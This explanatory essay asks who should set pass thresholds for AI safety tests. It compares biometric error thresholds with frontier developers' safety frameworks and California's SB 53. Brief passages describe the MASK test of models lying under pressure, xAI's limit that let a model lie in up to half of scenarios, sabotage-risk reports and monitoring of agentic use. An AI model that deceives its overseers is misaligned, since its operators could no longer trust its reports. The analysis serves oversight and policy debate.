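# Who gets to set pass thresholds for AI safety evaluations

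## What a pass threshold is and who has a hand in it

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system is safe enough to develop further, sell or use. It produces a measurement, such as an error rate or a score on a set of tasks, and someone must decide which results are good enough. The pass threshold is the value that a test result must reach, or stay below, for the system to be accepted. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own thresholds, and people disagree about whether they should. People have had the same dispute for much longer in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice, where the arithmetic is simple enough to show what choosing a threshold involves.

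### Two ways for a face match to go wrong

At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs the traveller and software turns the picture into a template, a mathematical description of the face. The software compares this template with one made from the passport photo and produces a similarity score. The gate opens if the score is above a certain value, called the match threshold.

The gate can fail in two ways. In a false match it opens for somebody carrying another person's passport; in a false non-match it stays shut for the rightful holder. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. (Engineers who count whole transactions, in which a traveller may have several tries, speak of false accept and false reject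 rates.)

Greg Fiumara, who tests fingerprint software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes his own experience of a false non-match in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. After a transatlantic flight, he tried a row of border kiosks, and they failed to match his face until he reached one in the corner. That one worked because it was better shielded from the light reflecting off his shaved head.

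When software at a passport gate compares faces with passport photos, genuine pairs tend to score high and impostor pairs low. But the scores overlap because of things like bad light, old photos and relatives who look alike, and the match threshold has to sit somewhere in that overlap. Raising it lets fewer impostors through but turns away more rightful passport holders, and lowering it does the reverse. NIST describes the same tradeoff in iris recognition.

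Engineers plot this as a detection error trade-off curve, which NIST devised in the late 1990s. One axis shows the false match rate, the other shows the false non-match rate, and each point on the curve is one setting of the match threshold. At one end the gate admits nearly everyone, including impostors, and at the other it admits almost nobody. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its existing curve. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the corner where both error rates are zero, so good engineering can reduce both at once.

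Which point on the curve to choose depends on the use. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 and one false non-match in 100,000 might be a good tradeoff. A phone owner who is wrongly rejected types a password instead. At an airport or a prison, the same false match rate could cause many disruptions a day, and in a search of crime-scene fingerprints, a false match can link an innocent person to the crime.

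### The setting and the requirement

A match threshold is a number someone sets in a matching algorithm. It has no meaning outside that algorithm because vendors' scores use different scales. A pass threshold is a limit on the resulting error rates. A border agency might require no more than one false match in 10,000 and no more than two in 100 rightful travellers turned away. The acceptance criterion is the full rule for passing, which covers the metric, the test conditions, the threshold and the consequences of failure.

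Disputes often confuse the setting with the requirement. Suppose police arrest the wrong person after a face search, and two critics complain that "the threshold was too low". One means that officers ran the software at too loose a setting, which they could change the same day. The other means that the force should never have bought software with error rates like these. A stricter setting wouldn't resolve the second complaint, because it would reduce wrongful arrests but miss more suspects.

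The confusion also makes it easy to write a requirement that any system can meet. An operator can meet any limit on false matches by raising the match threshold far enough, because a system that rejects everyone has a false match rate of zero. So a limit on false matches constrains a vendor only if the requirement also limits false non-matches at the same threshold. NIST applies this principle by ranking iris-recognition software on false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. It has also stopped using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally common, because that threshold is typically far from those used in practice.

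Test conditions matter as much as the threshold itself. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running set of face recognition results, each impostor pair consists of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random strangers, so a vendor that quotes a false match rate from random pairs has not met the same standard.

### A million impostor attempts

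Suppose an online bank uses face recognition to check its customers, and people make a million attempts to get into accounts that are not theirs. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts succeed. If the bank raises the match threshold until the rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred succeed, but more genuine customers are locked out of their accounts. How many more depends on how the algorithm trades off false matches against false rejections.

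Now add a second group of customers, whose false match rate at the same setting is ten times higher.

| Match setting | False matches per million impostor attempts, first group | False matches per million impostor attempts, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Stricter | 100 | 1,000 |

The bank has tightened its system tenfold, but the second group now has only the protection that the first group had before. An average can hide this. If the second group accounts for a tenth of the attempts, the stricter setting lets through 190 impostors per million overall. The system would pass a threshold of 1 in 5,000, or 200 per million, even though it would let 1 in 1,000 impostors into the second group's accounts.

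Differential performance is a difference in error rates between demographic groups at the same match threshold. NIST reported in December 2019 that false positive rates often varied across groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, although the pattern was reversed in a number of algorithms developed in China.

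The two errors have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on how the picture is taken, such as poor exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall traveller, and a better camera may fix them. False positive rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. NIST traces this to similarity scores that run higher or lower for some groups, which can happen when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from those groups. A single match threshold then produces different false positive rates for different groups. In its 2019 tests, NIST used one threshold per algorithm for all groups. It chose the value that gave three false matches in 100,000 in a separate experiment with police mugshots, and would have arrived at a different value with other photographs.

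The bank has several options, each with a drawback. It can raise the setting until the second group reaches 1 in 10,000, which turns away more genuine customers in both groups. It can use a separate setting for each group, which means sorting customers by race or age. Or it can write the requirement for the worst-served group instead of the average and wait for a vendor who can meet it.

### What a mistake costs

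There is a rule for where the match threshold ought to go, if one is willing to put a price on each error. It needs the score in the form of a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this score is for a genuine pair than for an impostor pair. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, set the rule out for the recognition of people by voice, and it holds for faces just as well. Accept when

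$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{impostor})} > \frac{\text{cost of a false match} \times \text{share of impostors}}{\text{cost of a false rejection} \times \text{share of genuine users}}$$

Accepting someone does harm only if that person is an impostor, so the expected harm grows with the damage a false match does, the share of impostors among the people being checked, and the probability that an impostor would produce this score. Rejecting someone does harm only if that person is genuine, so the expected harm grows with the damage a false rejection does, the share of genuine users, and the probability that a genuine user would produce this score. The rule comes from accepting whenever accepting has the lower expected harm, and rearranging that inequality.

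If 1% of a crowd are impostors and a false match is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 10. The score must then be ten times as typical of a genuine user as of an impostor. If a false match is only 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 1, and the system accepts anyone whose score is even slightly more typical of a genuine user. The algorithm, the crowd and the test results are the same in both cases, and only somebody's opinion of how bad a break-in is compared with a locked-out customer has changed.

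Lowering the share of impostors to 0.1% while keeping the cost ratio at 1,000 to 1 also gives a cut-off of about 1. People who want a looser cut-off can therefore argue either that fraud is rarer or that it matters less.

The test data do not show how serious each kind of error is or what share of impostors to expect in use. The tester chooses the mix of pairs in a test collection, and Brümmer and colleagues stress that the share of impostors depends entirely on the application. A headline accuracy figure does not help either, because with 1% impostors, a machine that accepts everybody is right 99% of the time.

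Practitioners often try to avoid choosing costs by fixing the false match rate at some respectable figure. Brümmer and colleagues argue that fixing the rate is itself a crude way of choosing costs, and that a bad rate does the same damage as bad costs, though the choice is harder to see. The rate is also certain to hold only on the data used to set it. In one of their demonstrations, a voice-recognition system was given recordings much cleaner than its usual input. It could still tell speakers apart almost perfectly, with an equal error rate of about 0.1%, but its likelihood ratios had become so poorly calibrated that its decisions were wrong far more often than that.

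Testers sometimes decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. For its 2016 evaluation of speaker recognition, NIST built the same ratio into the official score. Genuine speakers made up 1% of trials in one version and 0.5% in the other, and NIST averaged the results. If both errors count equally, those shares give cut-offs of 99 and 199. A laboratory that wants a single ranking can hardly avoid such a choice, and philosophers of science have long disputed whether testers can keep value judgments out of their work.

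The formula also allows only one value for the cost of a false match. The bank has to issue a refund and do some paperwork, while the customer may be left with an empty account in the week the rent is due. Whose cost the formula should use is a question of authority that further testing can't answer.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some evaluations test what a model can do if someone uses it to cause harm. Testers have it attack well-defended computer systems, or study how much further people get with a dangerous task when the model helps them. Other evaluations test how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards, or whether the model tends to deceive the people in charge of it. The developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model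 reaches a threshold.

Most of these are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Older industries use risk thresholds, which are limits stated as the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The US aviation regulator sets the aviation figure, and airlines and manufacturers must comply with it.

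AI developers have not done the same, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains why in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably because historical data and well-understood ways of failing are lacking. (Failures as rare as aviation's would hardly show up in testing anyway.) The computing power that went into a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since small models can be harmful and large ones benign. Developers therefore use capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum also grants that setting a risk threshold would mean difficult arguments over values, and that stakeholders from across the industry's supply chain, as well as users, should take part.

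Ziosi and colleagues accept capability as a proxy for risk but object that it leaves out factors such as who is likely to attack and what defences they would meet. They also worry about baselines, because many developers assess only how much risk a new model adds over their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release becomes the baseline for the next, total risk can climb steadily while every model passes.

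In a capability evaluation, a high score is a bad sign, so a model passes by scoring below the threshold. Scoring above it isn't quite a failure, but the developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough, which requires a second, usually vaguer threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so the decision depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

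On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development. A model is at that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.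 OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as well as to the threshold.

Other developers attach different consequences to their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

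That policy contains a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. Double means two ordinary years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

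A numerical threshold still left room for argument about whether models had crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It is hard to believe that 1.97 and 2.00 call for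 different precautions, but a threshold has to be set somewhere.

Anthropic's plans for that threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports. The company also reserves the right to pause whenever it chooses. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

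As with the passport gate, developers face a trade-off between two errors. They can treat a harmless model as dangerous and lose months, or treat a dangerous one as harmless. The burden of proof shifts the balance between them. OpenAI set a strict standard by acting on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI-research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so as not to rely on that judgement alone. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

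### Four roles, and five answers

Four parties have a hand in any threshold: the developer (in biometrics, the vendor), who builds the system; the tester, who measures it; the deployer, who uses it; and the people affected by its errors. Each has a different input to the cost rule. The developer's algorithm produces the score, and the tester finds out how often it is misleading. The deployer is best placed to know how many impostors turn up. The affected people know how an error harms them, but in most systems nobody has asked them.

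In biometrics, separate organisations usually fill these roles. A vendor submits software, NIST runs it on its own collection of images, and a border agency or a bank buys it. In frontier AI, one company can fill three of them. OpenAI built Astra, ran the evaluations, judged the results and was using the model internally before anyone outside could. Outside testers work on terms that the developer agrees to. METR saw a lot of Anthropic's private data, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The affected people are also harder to identify in frontier AI. For driverless cars, one engineering standard that Ziosi and colleagues describe lists pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates as well as drivers. For a model that might help a stranger build a weapon, the list would include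 almost everyone.

Any arrangement among these parties is open to capture, which happens when a rule or test meant to serve the public comes to favour those it is meant to constrain. Even without a bribe, a committee can choose easier photographs, a more lenient baseline or a narrower definition of failure, each with a respectable reason, without changing the published threshold.

Five views compete over who should draw the line.

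1. Developers should set their own thresholds, because they understand their systems best and can revise a rule as quickly as the technology changes.
2. An industry standards body should set them, so that all competitors work to the same line and none gains by lowering its own.
3. Government should set them, because only law can bind a company that would rather not comply.
4. Testers should publish the error rates in full and leave each deployer to choose, since the right balance depends on the use.
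5. The people who bear the errors should have a say, because the costs in the rule are largely theirs.

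## The view that developers should set their own thresholds

The company that trained a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, including the training records, unreleased versions and forecasts for the next model. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold, it relied on what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing such forecasts. An outside body applying the same threshold would have needed the same files and people who could interpret them.

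Developers can also move quickly. Early in 2026, readers noticed that Anthropic's wording about doubling the rate of progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording less than six weeks after publishing it. By contrast, a Californian bill usually takes effect the following January, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) presents flexibility as a strength, and the company expects to revise the framework significantly as the science matures.

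Another argument is that developers who set their own thresholds find it harder to avoid blame. If a regulator sets the threshold and a model that passed goes on to do harm, the developer can reply that it met the standard. A developer that chose its own threshold has no such excuse, and its customers and the courts will know whose judgement failed.

This is a decent argument for having developers propose thresholds and measure against them, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone. Knowing how often a safeguard fails doesn't settle how many failures other people should have to accept, as in the passport gate example. Developers' knowledge is also incomplete. Zinner found that Anthropic amended its stock-market filing on 2 November to admit that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards.

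Not all leading developers hold this view in its pure form. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it", and proposes legislation. In a more popular version of the view, developers set the thresholds and a government checks that they keep to them.

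### Trust but verify

California has put that version into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and later that year the state passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a response to the dilemma that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early but leave people exposed if it waits. So the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, which later lawmakers can use.

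SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few models had exceeded that amount when the law passed, according to analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the clause requiring the framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

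The legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It left each company to decide how capable a model has to be before the risk of such an incident is too high.

Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company may rewrite its framework, including the thresholds, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

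State officials can therefore check that a company has a framework, files incident reports, keeps its promises, and makes no false statements about catastrophic risk. They can't reject a threshold for being too lax. Moses observes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

This gives companies an incentive to keep their thresholds vague. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that scores above 20% on a named test, and another promises to act when risk becomes "significant". An attorney general could use a single test result to show that the first developer had broken its promise, but would find it much harder to show that the second had. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own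 framework.

The argument from blame also looks weaker given the size of the fines. The maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

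Still, the approach has spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers similar laws in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulating through published safety frameworks. Companies wrote their own frameworks before legislators required them, and GovAI describes those documents as a foundation for the laws. The laws make the frameworks compulsory but still leave the specifics to developers.

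California may now be moving away from letting developers set their own thresholds. Eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, the state released recommendations that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Carnegie report had also said that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. It defends the law mainly as a way to gather evidence, which is a more modest claim than saying that developers choose good thresholds.

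### How much help is "significant"?

Developers' thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare because the companies have largely settled on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found slight variations on this idea in the frameworks of six member firms. The Forum presents it as an emerging consensus between AI firms and biosafety experts, and it does suggest that the companies aren't setting thresholds at random.

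The developers' exact phrases differ. Anthropic's phrase below comes from its July 2026 policy, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | Wording of the threshold | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | How much help is significant |
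| OpenAI ("High" level) | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much assistance is meaningful |
| Google DeepMind | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | How much added harm is too much |

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Suppose that in a trial, novices complete 20% of a set of laboratory tasks with ordinary internet access and 30% with a model's help. Without violating their own frameworks, one company could call that increase significant and strengthen its safeguards, while another could call it modest and release the model.

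The Forum concedes that developers "must still exercise judgment" and that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare one organisation with another. It also does not specify which baseline to use. A comparison with the tools available in a fixed year keeps the threshold from shifting as everyone's models improve, but may become artificial over time.

The vagueness is defensible because a single test rarely settles whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even a model that gives excellent advice can't supply a laboratory or the materials. The Forum therefore recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, but admits that it is still unclear which combination is enough.

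When these companies do use numbers, they often measure their own pace. Anthropic uses a doubling of progress, and OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a generational advance in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In its latest change, in April 2026, Google DeepMind tried to notice less extreme risks sooner by adding a tier of "tracked capability levels" to the framework it announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

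### xAI's limit of one lie in two

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). For loss of control, xAI would deploy a system only if it kept "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". For misuse, the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

MASK is a set of questions that test whether a model will state what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. The tester first questions the model in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie. To find out what the model believes, the tester then asks about the same fact without that pressure. If the two answers conflict, the first counts as a lie. Under xAI's limit, a model that lied in 49 of 100 such scenarios would pass.

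It is hard to find a reason for setting the threshold at one half. Stelling and colleagues report that no company in their study, including xAI, documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept. An AI Lab Watch post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues dangerous aims of its own. That may be too harsh, because a model that lies readily under mild pressure can't be relied on to report its own conduct accurately. But a model could pass every MASK scenario and still be unsafe to give access to a company's servers.

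xAI also didn't apply the limit very strictly. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, it argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant, so its MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns". The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework made no exception for coding models.

An earlier draft had more demanding numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge with placeholder limits. For practical virology it suggested 15% as an example, compared with scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025. A leading model could have met that limit only if safeguards made it withhold answers. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version dropped the draft's capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released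 in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. Nolan (2025) covers the model's release in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

The August 2025 framework is no longer xAI's latest, so its limit of one in two can't be assumed to be the company's present commitment. xAI (2025) issued another framework in December, which sorts model behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, and xAI (2026) issued a further version in June. The company still uses the MASK benchmark, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a test of deception on a modified version. Changing a benchmark's questions can make the same numerical limit easier or harder to meet.

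### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), giving lower marks for "may consider" than for "will". One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria, another covered governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

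Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Scores for risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, were lower. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%.

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, as in the nuclear limits described earlier. No company gave both. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state what probability of it would be acceptable. xAI put its figure at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but set no tolerance for loss of control. Most companies also didn't specify how well their safeguards have to work or who makes the final decision on whether to pause.

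These scores need careful interpretation because the researchers graded documents. A company with good practices but a terse framework does badly, and one that sets a precise but reckless threshold can do well. SaferAI staff contributed to the earlier work that the benchmark comes from. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the study discloses. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers assessed.

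Developers could fairly reply that nobody knows how to put a probability on an AI catastrophe. The study partly supports this. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so there is less good practice to copy where the science is hardest. But seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept requires no new science, and the companies' scores for that were almost all 0%.

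### Amazon's 80% default

The dispute over Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, shows what can happen when a developer knows the right setting but leaves its customers to find it. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of Congress, at a total cost of $12.33. The ACLU used the default setting, which reported a match at a "confidence" of 80% or more. Rekognition matched 28 members to photos of other people. About 40% of these false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

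Confidence here is a similarity score, so 80% does not mean that one match in five is wrong. With 535 members and 25,000 photos, the software made about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the false match rate was about 1 in 480,000, far lower than the 1 in 10,000 that NIST suggests for a phone. Yet the software matched about one member in 19 to a suspect, because each search gave it 25,000 chances to make a mistake.

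Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokeswoman said that a threshold of 80% was fine for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that the company advised police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud business, said the recommended figure was 99%. He said Amazon had repeated the test at 99% with a collection of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

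The reply was technically sound, but Wood did not say how many genuine matches police would miss at 99%. Without that figure, the result is little help in judging whether 99% was a good choice. The ACLU answered that Amazon did nothing to make police use the higher setting. A police force could open an account and start searching at the default setting.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was Amazon's best-known police customer and had a database of about 300,000 jail photos. In January 2019, a spokesman told the news site Gizmodo that the office neither set nor used a confidence threshold. That April, Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* that deputies saw five candidates for every search, even when the software's confidence was low. Unless the database held several photos of the same person, at least four of the five had to be wrong.

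The office said in its defence that deputies treated the results as leads and checked them before acting. This is a real safeguard, but its quality depends on how carefully a deputy compares five similar faces. It also replaces the software's threshold with the deputy's own judgment, which nobody can measure.

The police could therefore use Amazon's default threshold of 80%, the 99% it recommended, or a list of five matches with no threshold. Amazon had the knowledge that is said to qualify developers to set thresholds, and it advised police to use a much stricter one than its default. But nobody had to follow that advice, and the default applied unless a customer changed it. No public body had ever adopted 80% as the standard for naming a suspect.

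In 2018 Wood suggested that the government might reasonably specify the confidence level police must meet. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, saying it hoped to give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely.

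## The view that an industry standards body should set them

The main argument for an industry standards body is that when every vendor has to meet the same threshold, none of them can win customers by lowering its own. Amazon's advice to police did not bind its competitors. Even if Amazon had required police to use a 99% threshold, a police department that wanted more matches could have bought software from another vendor.

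Supporters add that a committee drawn from several companies, universities and laboratories has seen more kinds of failure than one vendor's engineers have, and can change a threshold without waiting for a legislature. But companies that set a threshold together may choose one they can all already pass.

The FIDO Alliance, an association of technology and security companies that promotes logging in without passwords, has tried this in biometrics. In 2018 it began to certify biometric systems such as fingerprint readers. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*, the alliance wanted to spare vendors from proving their systems' accuracy to each customer, and customers from having to check it themselves.

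### Who writes FIDO's rules and who tests

Under the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024), a group of biometrics specialists writes the requirements and test procedures. A second working group runs the certification programme and approves its policies, and the board of directors oversees both.

Standards bodies do pool expertise. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) had editors including Stephanie Schuckers of Clarkson University, Greg Cannon of the biometrics company Crossmatch and Elham Tabassi of NIST. Version 4.1 (2025) had editors from Clarkson, Amazon, FIDO itself and iProov, which sells face verification. So vendors help write the requirements that vendors must meet. The policy defines roles for working groups, vendors, manufacturers and laboratories, but none for the people whose faces and fingers the systems will check.

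A vendor that wants a certificate applies to FIDO and signs a contract with a FIDO-accredited laboratory. The laboratory prepares a test plan, which FIDO's staff must approve. The vendor then hands over a working system with the match threshold already set. Nobody may change the threshold during the test, and the laboratory uses it to measure both kinds of error, so the vendor can't meet one error limit with a strict setting and the other with a loose one.

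Volunteers enrol and then try to verify themselves, which gives the false reject rate. The laboratory stores their attempts and later compares them with other volunteers' templates to find the false accept rate. It also tries to fool the system with fakes. The laboratory sends its report to the vendor and to FIDO, whose staff approve it, reject it or ask for clarification.

The published limit is only part of the acceptance criterion. In the 2019 design, 245 people made five attempts each, and the laboratory compared every attempt with the other 244 people's templates, making 298,900 impostor comparisons. A false accept rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce about 30 errors. FIDO allows for luck by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the limit. In its simulations, a system could make about 23 errors and still pass, but with a 95% interval it could have made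 only 17. FIDO chose 80% in August 2017, and that choice matters about as much as a modest change in the limit.

### How the limits moved

Each edition of the requirements contains a revision history, so anyone can see when the numbers changed. In the table, a spoofing attack means presenting a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a moulded fingertip. Laboratories try several types of attack, some simple and some that take more skill.

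| Version | False reject limit | Limit on successful spoofing attacks | False accept limit in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, June 2019 | 3% | 20% for five of six simple types and three of four harder types; 50% for the rest | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2.0, August 2020 | 5% | 7% for every type | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2.1, September 2021 | 5% | Level 1: 15%; Level 2: 7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3.0, March 2022 | Levels 1 and 2: 7%; Levels 1+ and 2+: 5% | Levels 1 and 1+: 15%; Levels 2 and 2+: 7% | Levels 1 and 2: 1 in 100; Levels 1+ and 2+: 1 in 10,000 |

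The FIDO Alliance's 2019 rule on spoofing was so lax that a fingerprint reader could pass even if one simple kind of fake finger and one harder kind each fooled it almost half the time. Version 2.0 of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* applied a 7% limit to every type of attack and raised the limit on rejecting genuine users to 5%. The entry in the revision history reads "Change FRR to 5%, Change in PAD requirements to 7%", with no reason given (FRR is the false reject rate, and PAD is the detection of spoofing attacks).

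FIDO may have accepted more false rejections in exchange for better security, since a system that screens more strictly for fakes will also reject more real fingers. The two reject rates are not strictly comparable, though, because the same revision redefined "attempt" and "transaction".

Thirteen months later FIDO split the spoofing limit in two. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), a system earns Level 1 if it stops all but 15% of attacks and Level 2 if it stops all but 7%. Perhaps too few products could manage 7%, but again the revision history gives no reason. It also gives no reason for the new levels in version 3.0 of the requirements, which allow a false reject rate of 7%.

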